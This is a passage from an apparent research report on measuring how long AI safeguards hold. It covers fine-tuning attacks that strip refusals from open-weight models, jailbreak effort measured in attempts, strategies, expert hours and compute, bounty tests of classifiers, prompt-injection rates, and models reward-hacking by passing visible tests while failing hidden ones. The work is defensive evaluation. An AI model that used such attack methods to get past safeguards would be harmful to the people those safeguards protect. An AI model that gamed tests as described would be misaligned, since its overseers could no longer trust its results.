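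A delay is more useful when the person training the model isn't trying to remove the safeguard. Someone who fine-tunes a model to answer customer emails will stop when it answers them well, while a determined attacker will keep training, or try other settings, until the safeguard fails.

Hossain and colleagues found that CRL, a defence that alters how a model represents harmful requests internally, helped only against accidental damage. It reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on their scale from 0 to 1. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. A test that used only malicious fine-tuning would not have shown the benefit.

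Accidental damage can also build up slowly at first. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses fine-tuning that initially has almost nothing to do with safety. Because the loss is curved, the direction of training gradually turns towards weights on which safe behaviour depends. For short training times t, and under the paper's conditions, the movement in those sensitive directions is at least about

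(γ/2) × t² − ε × t.

Here ε limits how much the training affects those directions at the start, and γ reflects how strongly the curvature turns the training towards them. Once the first term dominates, doubling the training time roughly quadruples this minimum. A safety check early in fine-tuning could therefore find little damage even though much more will follow.

Slowing training prevents this damage only if it slows the loss of safety more than it slows useful learning. SpecDef isn't yet selective in this way, because at full strength it stops all training. Rosati and colleagues propose that future versions could resist training only on particular kinds of data. They also suggest such constraints could protect against reward hacking, but they did not test this.

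Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take a determined attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Trying several learning rates adds little to that. Running the TAR attack at all five rates in the experiment would take about 840 steps in total.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that an attacker can skip further training and still get harmful answers from models protected against fine-tuning. The number of training steps a model withstands therefore does not limit such attacks.

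## Testing how much effort a jailbreak takes

A jailbreak needs only a prompt, so anyone who can use a chatbot can try one. Researchers measure effort by the number of attempts, conversation turns or expert hours, or the amount of compute, that an attacker uses before the model gives harmful help.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the simplest case, every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as for hacks in training, reaches one half at

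n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

If 1 percent of attempts succeed, the median attacker needs 69 attempts, and if 0.1 percent succeed, 693. Cutting the success rate tenfold makes the attack ten times as long, and only a success rate of zero prevents it. Luck also matters, since at a 1 percent success rate one attacker in ten gets through within 11 attempts.

The difference between 69 and 693 attempts matters to a person who types each one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, or 114 an hour. At that pace, 69 attempts take 36 minutes and 693 take about six hours, and a casual user would probably give up before then. A program that makes ten attempts a second needs about 7 seconds for 69 attempts and 69 seconds for 693.

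A company can make the success rate matter for the program too by limiting how many times the program can try. If the company closes an account after 50 attempts, the program succeeds 39 percent of the time at the higher rate and 5 percent of the time at the lower one. This works only if opening a new account is harder than making another 50 attempts.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always refuses half of all harmful requests and complies with each of the others on 2 percent of attempts. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but after 69 attempts per request the attacker has broken only 38 percent of the requests, and that share can never pass 50 percent. The formula would have predicted 50 percent after 69 attempts and nearly 100 percent eventually.

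But attackers also learn, which reduces the number of attempts they need. If the success rate starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 100 attempts, the median falls from 693 attempts to about 250. Attackers can often reuse a jailbreak that has worked once, so the second harmful answer may take only one more attempt.

These complications affect how to read a published success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in what the model reads). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran 1,810 selected attacks. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in an estimated 27.0 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent and scenarios equally hard, those figures would imply success rates of 2.1 and 0.6 percent per attempt, and medians of about 33 and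 117 attempts to the first success. But Astra's result would be the same if attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 8.5 percent of scenarios and never succeeded in the rest. Success rates at different numbers of attempts help to distinguish these cases, and OpenAI plots them for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. If scenarios were equally hard, Astra's rate at 15 attempts would be nearly 15 times its rate at one, while in the second case the two rates would be equal.

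### Ten strategies per task

Talokar and colleagues ran their strategy-counting test on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The test covered 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways. The attacker, also built from AI models, tried up to ten strategies and stopped at the first success. A jailbreak counted only if the agent completed every stage of the attacker's plan. If all ten strategies failed, the task was censored, meaning that the number of strategies needed was known only to be more than ten.

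The harm scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, based on criteria such as whether it used the right tools in the right order. The last column averages the results with and without hints about which tools the agent had.

| Model | Harm score, one direct request | Harm score, 5 strategies | Harm score, 10 strategies | Jailbroken within 10 strategies |
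|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

Trying ten strategies instead of five raised the harm score by only three to five points. If every strategy had the same chance of working on every task, and the harm score behaved like a success rate, the second five would have added about 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of the actual four. Jailbreaks seem to succeed early on some tasks and take much longer on others, so extrapolating from the first few strategies would overstate how vulnerable the models were to a persistent attacker.

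The effort a strategy represents also depends on the attacker. When Talokar and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with X-Teaming, an earlier automated attacker designed for chatbots, five strategies produced a harm score of 2.2. Their own attacker reached 28.0 with the same number. Anyone who reports that a model withstood five strategies therefore has to say which attacker was used.

The number of turns in a conversation is an even worse measure of a real attacker's limits, because an attacker whose conversation is going badly can open a new one. A limit on turns is useful mainly to a company that monitors whole conversations and wants to know how much warning it would get.

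### Jailbreaks in other languages

Earlier studies of chatbots found that models were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data. To test this on agents, Talokar and colleagues repeated the attacks on three models in six other languages and estimated a hazard ratio for each language relative to English on the same tasks. A ratio above 1 means each new strategy was more likely to succeed in that language than in English.

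The results followed no consistent pattern. For Gemini 3 Flash, jailbreaks came sooner in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with the largest effect in Urdu (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.08). For GPT-5.1, no language clearly differed from English. For Qwen3-Next, jailbreaks came later in Hindi and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu). Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval.

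Qwen's delay in Telugu was not a safety gain. In the conversations, the agent often used its tools imperfectly, so its output fell short of the attacker's goal and the attempt didn't count as a jailbreak. Its harm score in Telugu was one of its two highest in any language. A more capable agent that was equally willing to help would probably have been jailbroken sooner. Judging errors are a less likely explanation, because human annotators checked 260 verdicts on whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal, and nearly all the successes the AI judge reported were real (a precision of 0.99).

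Talokar and colleagues also tried three simple defences on Qwen3-Next with a budget of five strategies. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt cut the harm score by 37 percent on average and performance on harmless tasks by about 6 percent. A moderation filter cut the harm score by 10 percent, and a classifier meant to detect jailbreaks barely changed it. Because these tests used only one budget, a lower harm score could mean that jailbreaks came later, became rarer or did less damage.

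### Expert hours

AISI reported a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak between two tests, six months apart, of unnamed leading systems. In both tests, the experts looked for a universal jailbreak, so getting one bad answer about biological misuse was not enough.

In the earlier test, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. In the later one, an expert spent more than seven hours developing a new attack. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack, so the two figures measure different work. They are still comparable for judging misuse, because attackers can search the internet too. Once a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop becomes public, the next person may need only minutes to use it, until the company fixes the vulnerability. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its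 experts to develop a new jailbreak.

In the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of AISI's testing team, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and also gives a comparison within one model. The Decoder reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

| System | Harmful requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier test | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
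| Unnamed, six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful categories | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The GPT-5.5 test and the earlier seven-hour test used requests on different subjects, so the six-hour result doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

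Robustness also varies between companies, though by less than that 40-fold rise. Davies says recent models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. He attributes the improvement to companies' investment in defences, not to smarter models. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness.

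A tester's access also affects how many hours a jailbreak takes. OpenAI set up custom configurations to help AISI test its safeguards, and AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. An outsider without that help, who might also lose an account, would presumably need longer to find the same flaws.

### Paying people to break one defence

A few expert tests can't show how widely the time to failure varies. Anthropic has collected far more data by offering rewards to anyone who could break its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations and block harmful ones. The classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow.

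*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of an early version of the classifiers. VentureBeat reported that nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a reward of $15,000. Winning required a single attack that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty for this generation of classifiers had turned up one universal jailbreak, and that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing costs.

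The result depends heavily on how many questions a jailbreak must get answered. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of getting an answer to each of eight questions, independently. It gets at least one answer 99.6 percent of the time, six or more 14 percent of the time, and all eight 0.4 percent of the time. A developer who requires all eight can correctly say the attack almost always fails, while a critic who posts a single bad answer online can correctly say it works on the same model.

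Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called an attack a high-risk flaw if it got a system to answer at least six questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

| Classifier system | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
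|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

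The production version's rate is the lowest, but it is based on only one flaw. If that system were no more robust than the last generation, and flaws turned up at random, it would still do this well about 15 percent of the time. The conditions also changed between tests. For the two newest systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with grading guides, which probably made them more efficient. It also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for partial ones, which may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that answered six questions.

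Cunningham and colleagues prefer flaws per thousand attempts to discovery time because discovery time depends more on how much testing a system received. They report that the production version's only flaw took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of flaws grows, even if each flaw is equally hard to find. If every undiscovered flaw had the same constant chance of being found each hour, and took 30 hours to find on average, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take a little over two hours on average.

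The 30-hour figure also leaves out everyone who found nothing, which is the same mistake as dropping the runs that never failed from the ten-run example. All participants together worked an estimated 1,736 hours and found one flaw. At a constant hazard, the average time to find a flaw would be nearly 60 times the successful attacker's 30 hours. Skill varies so much that neither number describes a typical attacker, but a company estimating how often its users will find a flaw should start from the 1,736-hour total.

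A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam under two attacks that had got past the earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one attack and to 32.3 percent under the other. An attacker who needs correct instructions may therefore have to keep searching after the first jailbreak, and a test that counts any compliant answer as a failure would record the failure too early.

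### Compute and automated attackers

When jailbreaking is automated, the hours a person spends on a jailbreak no longer measure its difficulty. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone who has such a tool pays mainly for computing and access to the model.

Developers run similar searches on their own models. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $1.4 million, about 100 times the $14,000 below which FAR.AI's testers had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total shows how much effort OpenAI put in but not how long the model withstood it, because researchers fixed jailbreaks as they learned of them and kept searching, so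 the GPU-hours cover many versions of the safeguards. To measure time to failure, a developer would record the compute used before each discovery and restart the count after each fix.

### Whether attack or defence gets cheaper faster

An early result suggested that safety training only delays jailbreaks. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that grows stronger as the attacker adds examples to one long prompt. Safety training raised the number of examples needed, but success still grew with the number of examples at the same rate as before, following a power law. The training therefore in effect multiplied the required number by a constant. Such a defence works only while the required examples are too many to fit in a prompt, and later models accept longer prompts.

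Developers have since moved to adversarial training with automated attackers. OpenAI built GPT-Red, which tries a prompt, observes the response and adjusts. The company used it while training its production models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a direct prompt injection test one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. If attempts were independent, the median number of tries needed for a successful attack would be about six times as high.

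The size of such a gain depends on the test attacker. On OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, which uses GPT-Red's attacks, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold drop in failures. Gray Swan's results, converted to a rate per attempt, imply a drop of about 3.5-fold. The tests differ in other ways, but a model trained against GPT-Red should do best against that attacker.

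Old attacks can also make a new model look more robust than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Astra's system card, the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were designed to break earlier models, so those models score worse. Tests with attackers that OpenAI kept out of training are better evidence that Astra's robustness generalizes. These attackers could adapt over several turns, and a model counted as safe only if it resisted every attempt they were allowed. Astra also did better than its predecessors in these tests, even without the classifiers that protect it in normal use.

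Stronger models also help attackers. OpenAI noted, when describing an automated attacker for its Atlas browser, that the attacker becomes more capable as the underlying models improve, and that reinforcement learning can put more compute into the search. If the failure rate falls sixfold but each attempt comes to take a sixth of the effort over the same period, a real attacker is no worse off. Davies says that AISI's testers have responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks.

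Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared how attacks and adversarial training scale with compute, mostly on classification tasks such as spam detection. More attack compute steadily raised the success rate, even against adversarially trained models, and attacks scaled faster than adversarial training for every model studied. Howe and colleagues thought the defender might still gain the advantage in the long run, because larger models learned more from each adversarial example.

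That comparison of compute on both sides favours the attacker more than a hosted service would, since the company can also limit attempts, close accounts and fix a jailbreak after it appears. A developer does adversarial training once per model, while every attacker who can't copy an existing jailbreak has to search for a new one. Defences can also become more efficient. Anthropic's production classifiers use 3.5 percent of the extra compute that the last generation needed, with a lower measured rate of flaws. If a model's weights are public, the developer loses most of these advantages, and the growth rates that Howe and colleagues measured give a more complete picture of the balance between attacker and defender.

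## Reporting a measured delay

Other people can use a measured delay only if they know how the researchers obtained it. An engineer planning a longer training run, or a company expecting a better-funded attacker, has to work out what the result means for their own case, and they can't do that from a percentage alone.

### A specimen report

This table reports the ten-run example on one page. The failure times are the same as before, and the other details are also invented.

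| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure threshold | First step at which at least half of the 256 outputs are hacks. At a 10 percent threshold, the medians are 70 and 170 steps. |
| Failure detector | A hack passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones. A person checked 200 outputs per group and disagreed with 3 labels without the measure and 4 with it. |
| Clock | Training steps. A step takes 0.25 GPU-hours without the measure and 0.35 with it. |
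| Comparison system | Same starting model, problems, learning rate and drift penalty, without the measure |
| Budget and settings | 400 steps, one learning rate, one set of problems, nothing else tried |
| Runs | 10 per group, with different random seeds and none left out |
| Failures without the measure | Steps 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 140, 180 |
| Failures with the measure | Steps 110, 130, 150, 180, 220, 280 |
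| Unfailed runs | None without the measure, 4 with it, all stopped at step 400 as planned. No run crashed or collapsed. |
| Median time to failure | 90 steps (range 70 to 140) without the measure, 220 (130 to over 400) with it |
| Mean up to step 400 | 103 steps without the measure, 267 with it |
| Capability lost | At step 50, before any run failed, the models solved 42 percent of test problems honestly without the measure and 40 percent with it. |
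| Cost of the measure | 40 percent more compute per step |
| Testers | The developers of the measure. Nobody else has tested it. |

With so few runs, the lists of failure times give both survival curves in full, so readers can calculate any summary they need. A larger test should publish the same data as a file. The range after each median extends from the second-earliest to the second-latest of the ten runs. It misses the true median only if at least nine runs fall on the same side of it, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

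A delay reported in steps needs a conversion to compute because the measure can change how much compute each step uses. The median run fails after 90 steps without the measure and 220 with it, which is 144 percent later. At 0.25 GPU-hours per step without the measure and 0.35 with it, those runs fail after 22.5 and 77 GPU-hours, which is 242 percent later. The difference between the two percentages comes entirely from the extra compute the measure uses per step. A measure that wasted compute and did nothing else would also appear to delay hacking when the delay is counted in GPU-hours.

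The capability entry compares the two groups at the same step to check whether the measure only slows learning. If the protected models had solved 25 percent of the problems at step 50, slower training might explain much of the delay. Similarly, researchers who tune the settings of their own measure but leave the ordinary comparison system on its defaults will credit the measure with the benefit of the tuning.

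For a fine-tuning attack, the entry on budget and settings would list every dataset, learning rate and training algorithm the testers tried, and give the share of attempts that succeeded. For a jailbreak test, it would include the hours spent by testers who found no jailbreak. The last entry matters because outside testers have often found much less resistance than developers reported.

### What "144 percent" leaves out

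If a press release shortened all this to "delays hacking by 144%", the figure would be correct, since 220 is 144 percent more than 90, but readers couldn't tell that the delay is 130 steps. Some would think runs last 1.44 times as long, when the median run lasts 2.44 times as long. Readers also wouldn't learn that four protected runs never hacked during the test, or that one hacked at step 110, only 50 steps after the earliest unprotected run.

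The same 20 runs give different figures depending on the summary statistic. The earliest failures give 83 percent, the mean up to step 200 gives 72 percent, and the mean up to step 400 gives 159 percent. Researchers who pick a statistic after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one, so a report should name the statistic they chose before the runs began.

A fair report of the delay fits in one sentence: "In ten runs of up to 400 steps, the measure moved the median onset of hacking from step 90 to step 220, and four runs ended without any hacking, whereas hacking occurred in every run without the measure."

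### Wording that fits the evidence

Saying that a measure "delays" or "prevents" failure is also a claim about what happens after the test. The table lists four kinds of evidence and the wording each can support, with examples from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No run fails before the test ends | "No failure within this budget" | Cautious reward-model ensembles with a small drift penalty, over 3,000 steps |
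| Runs fail later with the measure | "Later failure" | Prompts that forbade hacking, after which all four models still learned to hack |
| Fewer runs have failed at a fixed point | "Fewer failures by this horizon" | Easier coding problems, on which six of ten runs hacked by step 400 instead of all ten |
| A proof, with evidence that its conditions hold | "Prevention under stated assumptions" | The stopping rule that works if the developer has not underestimated the angle between two rewards |

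A claim of "no failure within this budget" should include the number of runs. After ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate within the budget could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

The ten-run example supports the claim of "later failure" well. As with the easier coding problems, the difference between six and ten failures is weaker evidence for "fewer failures by step 400". More runs could strengthen the evidence for either claim, but no number of runs would justify a claim of "prevention".

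### Why better attacks shorten the time to failure

For a deliberate attack, the wording should also name the attacks that the testers tried. A system's time to failure against the best possible attacker is the shortest time that any attack needs. Testers can only try some attacks, so

shortest time over all attacks ≤ shortest time over the attacks tested.

Adding an attack to the test can only shorten the measured delay or leave it unchanged. A delay measured against known attacks is therefore an upper estimate of how long the system would resist a better one. Chance can still make the measured delay too short, for example if one of 40 attempts succeeds because of a lucky seed, so testers should repeat the successful attack. Attackers who don't know the best method may also need longer than the testers did.

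This reasoning applies to the time to failure but not to the delay. Suppose the tested attacks break an unprotected model in 30 steps and a protected one in 60. Someone then finds an attack that breaks the unprotected model in 5 steps but still needs 60 against the protected one. The delay grows from 30 steps to 55, although the protected model is no safer than before. A report should therefore give both times as well as the difference.

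The upper estimate also applies only to the kind of attack tested. A safety measure that takes many training steps to fail may still fail quickly under the training-free attacks that *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes.

Results also go out of date when the model changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, recommends retesting the affected parts after a material change to the model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or release method.

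### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Few developers publish results of this kind for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of six image and video generators and of the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organizations. Of these 16 models, only gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had documentation that reported tests of tampering with the weights. As far as the researchers knew, it was also the only frontier open-weight model with published adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. They caution that other developers may have run tests without mentioning them.

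*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests, in which the researchers assumed a skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure and a compute budget of more than $1 million. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general capability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using expert data and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking challenges.

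The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and without hints no version completed any of the simulated network attacks.

These tests measured how dangerous the model could become once its safeguards were gone. Wallace and colleagues don't report how many training steps it took to remove the refusals, so the results don't show how long the safeguard lasted. Leaving this out is reasonable for a release decision, because an attacker with this budget can almost certainly remove the refusals, and the decision then depends on what the model can do without them.

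The closest figure to a time to failure is an estimate of how many attempts a model would need to solve hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues extended a fitted curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones. They note that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

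Compared with the specimen, the disclosure is strongest on outside review. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reviewers made 22 recommendations about the testing method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked highly urgent, and published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. The model card also describes results on the hacking challenges as likely lower bounds on capability, since better tools or methods could raise them. A lower bound on capability corresponds to the upper estimate for time to failure, because a better attacker would get more out of the model.

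The disclosure gives less detail about variation between training runs and comparison with other models. The biology results appear to rest on one main training run, and the published confidence intervals don't show how much a second run would differ. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1, but two stronger open models came out during the testing and closed much of that gap. Any claim that a model adds little risk beyond existing ones therefore needs to include the date of the comparison.

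### Disclosure since gpt-oss

gpt-oss is no longer the only large open-weight model with a published test of this kind. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. The company says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, and that the resulting models gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models give. It gives no scores, training steps or attack budget for this test. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions the test only briefly, referring to "refusal-suppressed variants". Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, but the company's account of their work doesn't mention fine-tuning.

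Thinking Machines says Inkling is not among the most capable models, so Casper and colleagues' statement might still be true under a strict definition of "frontier". Either way, outsiders can learn much less from the Inkling disclosure than from OpenAI's.

Detailed testing still seems rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

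Some developers have started to endorse higher standards. The framework from Z.AI and Concordia AI calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for an open-weight release. It also says that risk estimates are more uncertain for open models than for hosted ones, and that reports should reflect this. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave vetted security partners access first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of that release doesn't mention fine-tuning attacks.

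CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, contrasts public capability rankings, which update within hours of a release, with safety tests that developers run privately and don't have to publish. This contrast is overstated for jailbreak tests, since outside groups such as FAR.AI publish comparisons, but it describes fine-tuning tests of open models fairly well. Government testing may not make more results public, because according to the journal, a US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review before release and a classified benchmarking process.

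### One headline number for each use

A company choosing between two safety measures can't read a full page on each, so it is reasonable to want one score for each measure, which is part of why capability rankings are popular. If researchers don't supply a number, somebody else will probably take one from the abstract. This table suggests a different number for each common use, because the safety measure that works best in a short test may not work best in a long one.

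| Use | Headline number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how long to train | Steps available at an accepted risk of failure | 109 with the measure and 59 without, at a 9 percent risk |
| Comparing measures in research | Gain in mean time to failure up to a fixed horizon | 164 steps over the first 400 |
| Judging a safeguard in open weights | Cost of the cheapest successful attack that leaves the model useful, and the amount spent searching for it | $15, after a $600 search (invented) |
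| Running a hosted chatbot | Share of harmful tasks on which an attacker succeeds within the attempts an account allows | 20 percent within 50 attempts (invented) |
| Deciding whether to release weights | Highest dangerous capability after an attack, compared with models already available | The gpt-oss tests |

Each number comes with the limit under which it holds, and people should quote the two together. The cost of searching for the cheapest attack shows how hard the testers looked. A $15 attack found after $600 of searching is bad for the defender, while a safeguard that nobody broke in a $20 search has barely been tested.

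Developers will also optimize whatever number people compare. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test with a fixed list of attacks would create a similar incentive, because developers could tune a defence to the list. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster to their weakened attack in this way. Whoever runs a public comparison should keep some attacks secret and regularly add new ones, even though this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

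## Deciding what a delay is worth

Extra time is most useful when somebody can use it to stop the failure, and people who protect buildings have judged barriers this way for decades. *Physical Security*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the laboratory's central concept as making sure that intruders need more time to steal materials or sabotage a facility than responders need to stop them. Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) presents a similar idea for computer networks.

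### Comparing protection with detection and response

Schwartau's test is

P > D + R,

where P is how long the protection holds under attack, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender then takes to stop it. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery store. Sensors notice a smashed window within a second, and the robbers expect the police about two minutes later. An ordinary window breaks at once, so P is zero and the robbers have 121 seconds inside. Glass that resisted a hammer for three minutes would pass the test.

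The test compares P, the clock time to failure, with the time needed for detection and response, so the length of a delay isn't enough to tell whether a measure passes. Suppose detection and response take 18 hours. A safety measure that raises P from 12 hours to 22 gives the defender enough time to act. A measure that raises P from 2 hours to 12 adds the same ten hours, but the attack still succeeds before the defender can stop it.

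Time that passes before anyone can notice the attack doesn't help the defender. Sandia National Laboratories calls detection timely only if it comes early enough for the remaining obstacles to delay the intruder until responders arrive. An attacker might spend 30 hours developing a jailbreak on a downloaded model and then use it on a company's chatbot, where it works within ten minutes. The company would have only those ten minutes to respond, because it couldn't see the earlier work.

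### Safes rated in minutes

Safe makers already sell safes by how long they resist attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) covers classes such as TL-15, for tool-resistant safes rated for 15 minutes. A bulletin from UL (2009) lists classes up to TXTL-60X6, for safes rated for 60 minutes against torches, explosives and tools used on the body as well as the door.

American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the TL-15 test, in which two skilled testers with the manufacturer's drawings try to open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while they are using their tools, and the safe passes if they haven't succeeded after 15 minutes. The test specifies who attacks, what counts as failure and how time is counted, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks. A shop whose guards arrive in ten minutes can therefore rely on it,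 but the owner of a house an hour from the nearest police station can't.

AI safeguards are harder to rate than safes. A burglar has to open each safe separately and in person, but anyone who copies a working jailbreak may be able to use it. Working time also differs from elapsed time. A safe tester's clock stops during breaks, while alarms and guards keep going, so the rating slightly understates how long the defender has. If an AI safeguard takes 40 hours of work to break, a person might need a working week, but an automated attacker that doesn't take breaks could finish in less than two days.

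### One attacker or ten

Suppose one attacker has a median time to success of 40 hours, and the company needs 18 hours to detect the attack and stop it. The median passes Schwartau's test, but an attacker can be lucky. If the hazard is constant, the chance that at least one of n independent attackers succeeds within t hours is

1 − 0.5^(n × t/40).

For 18 hours, that is 27 percent with one attacker and 96 percent with ten. A faster response lowers both figures.

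| Detection and response | One attacker | Ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 27% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 7% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 16% |
| 6 minutes | 0.2% | 1.7% |

In this model, responding 18 times as fast reduces the risk exactly as much as making the attack take 18 times as long, so a company can choose whichever is cheaper.

The example assumes that every attacker is equally skilled, works without a break and has the same chance of success in each hour. If attackers first have to learn how the safeguard works, the hazard starts low and rises. If it rises in proportion to time and the median stays at 40 hours, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds before an 18-hour response is complete is 13 percent with one attacker and 75 percent with ten.

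The example also assumes that the company detects every attack. If it misses one attack in ten and those attackers continue until they succeed, the risk from a single attacker rises from 27 to 34 percent. Even an instant response to the other nine attacks would leave a risk of 10 percent.

If the ten attackers share only successful jailbreaks, the chance of a breach stays at 96 percent, but more of them get in. If they work separately, an average of 2.7 of the ten succeed within 18 hours. If they share, all ten have access as soon as one succeeds. Blocking the successful attacker's account is then not enough, so the company has to fix the vulnerability.

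Sharing unfinished work can also bring the first breach forward. Suppose a jailbreak always takes 40 hours of work. If ten people work separately, none will have finished when the company stops them after 18 hours. If they could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in four hours. But ten people who all try the same published attack will tend to succeed or fail together, so their combined risk is closer to that of one attacker.

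### In a developer's own training run

In a developer's own training run, the response is to stop the run. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", so detecting the problem and deciding what to do take additional time.

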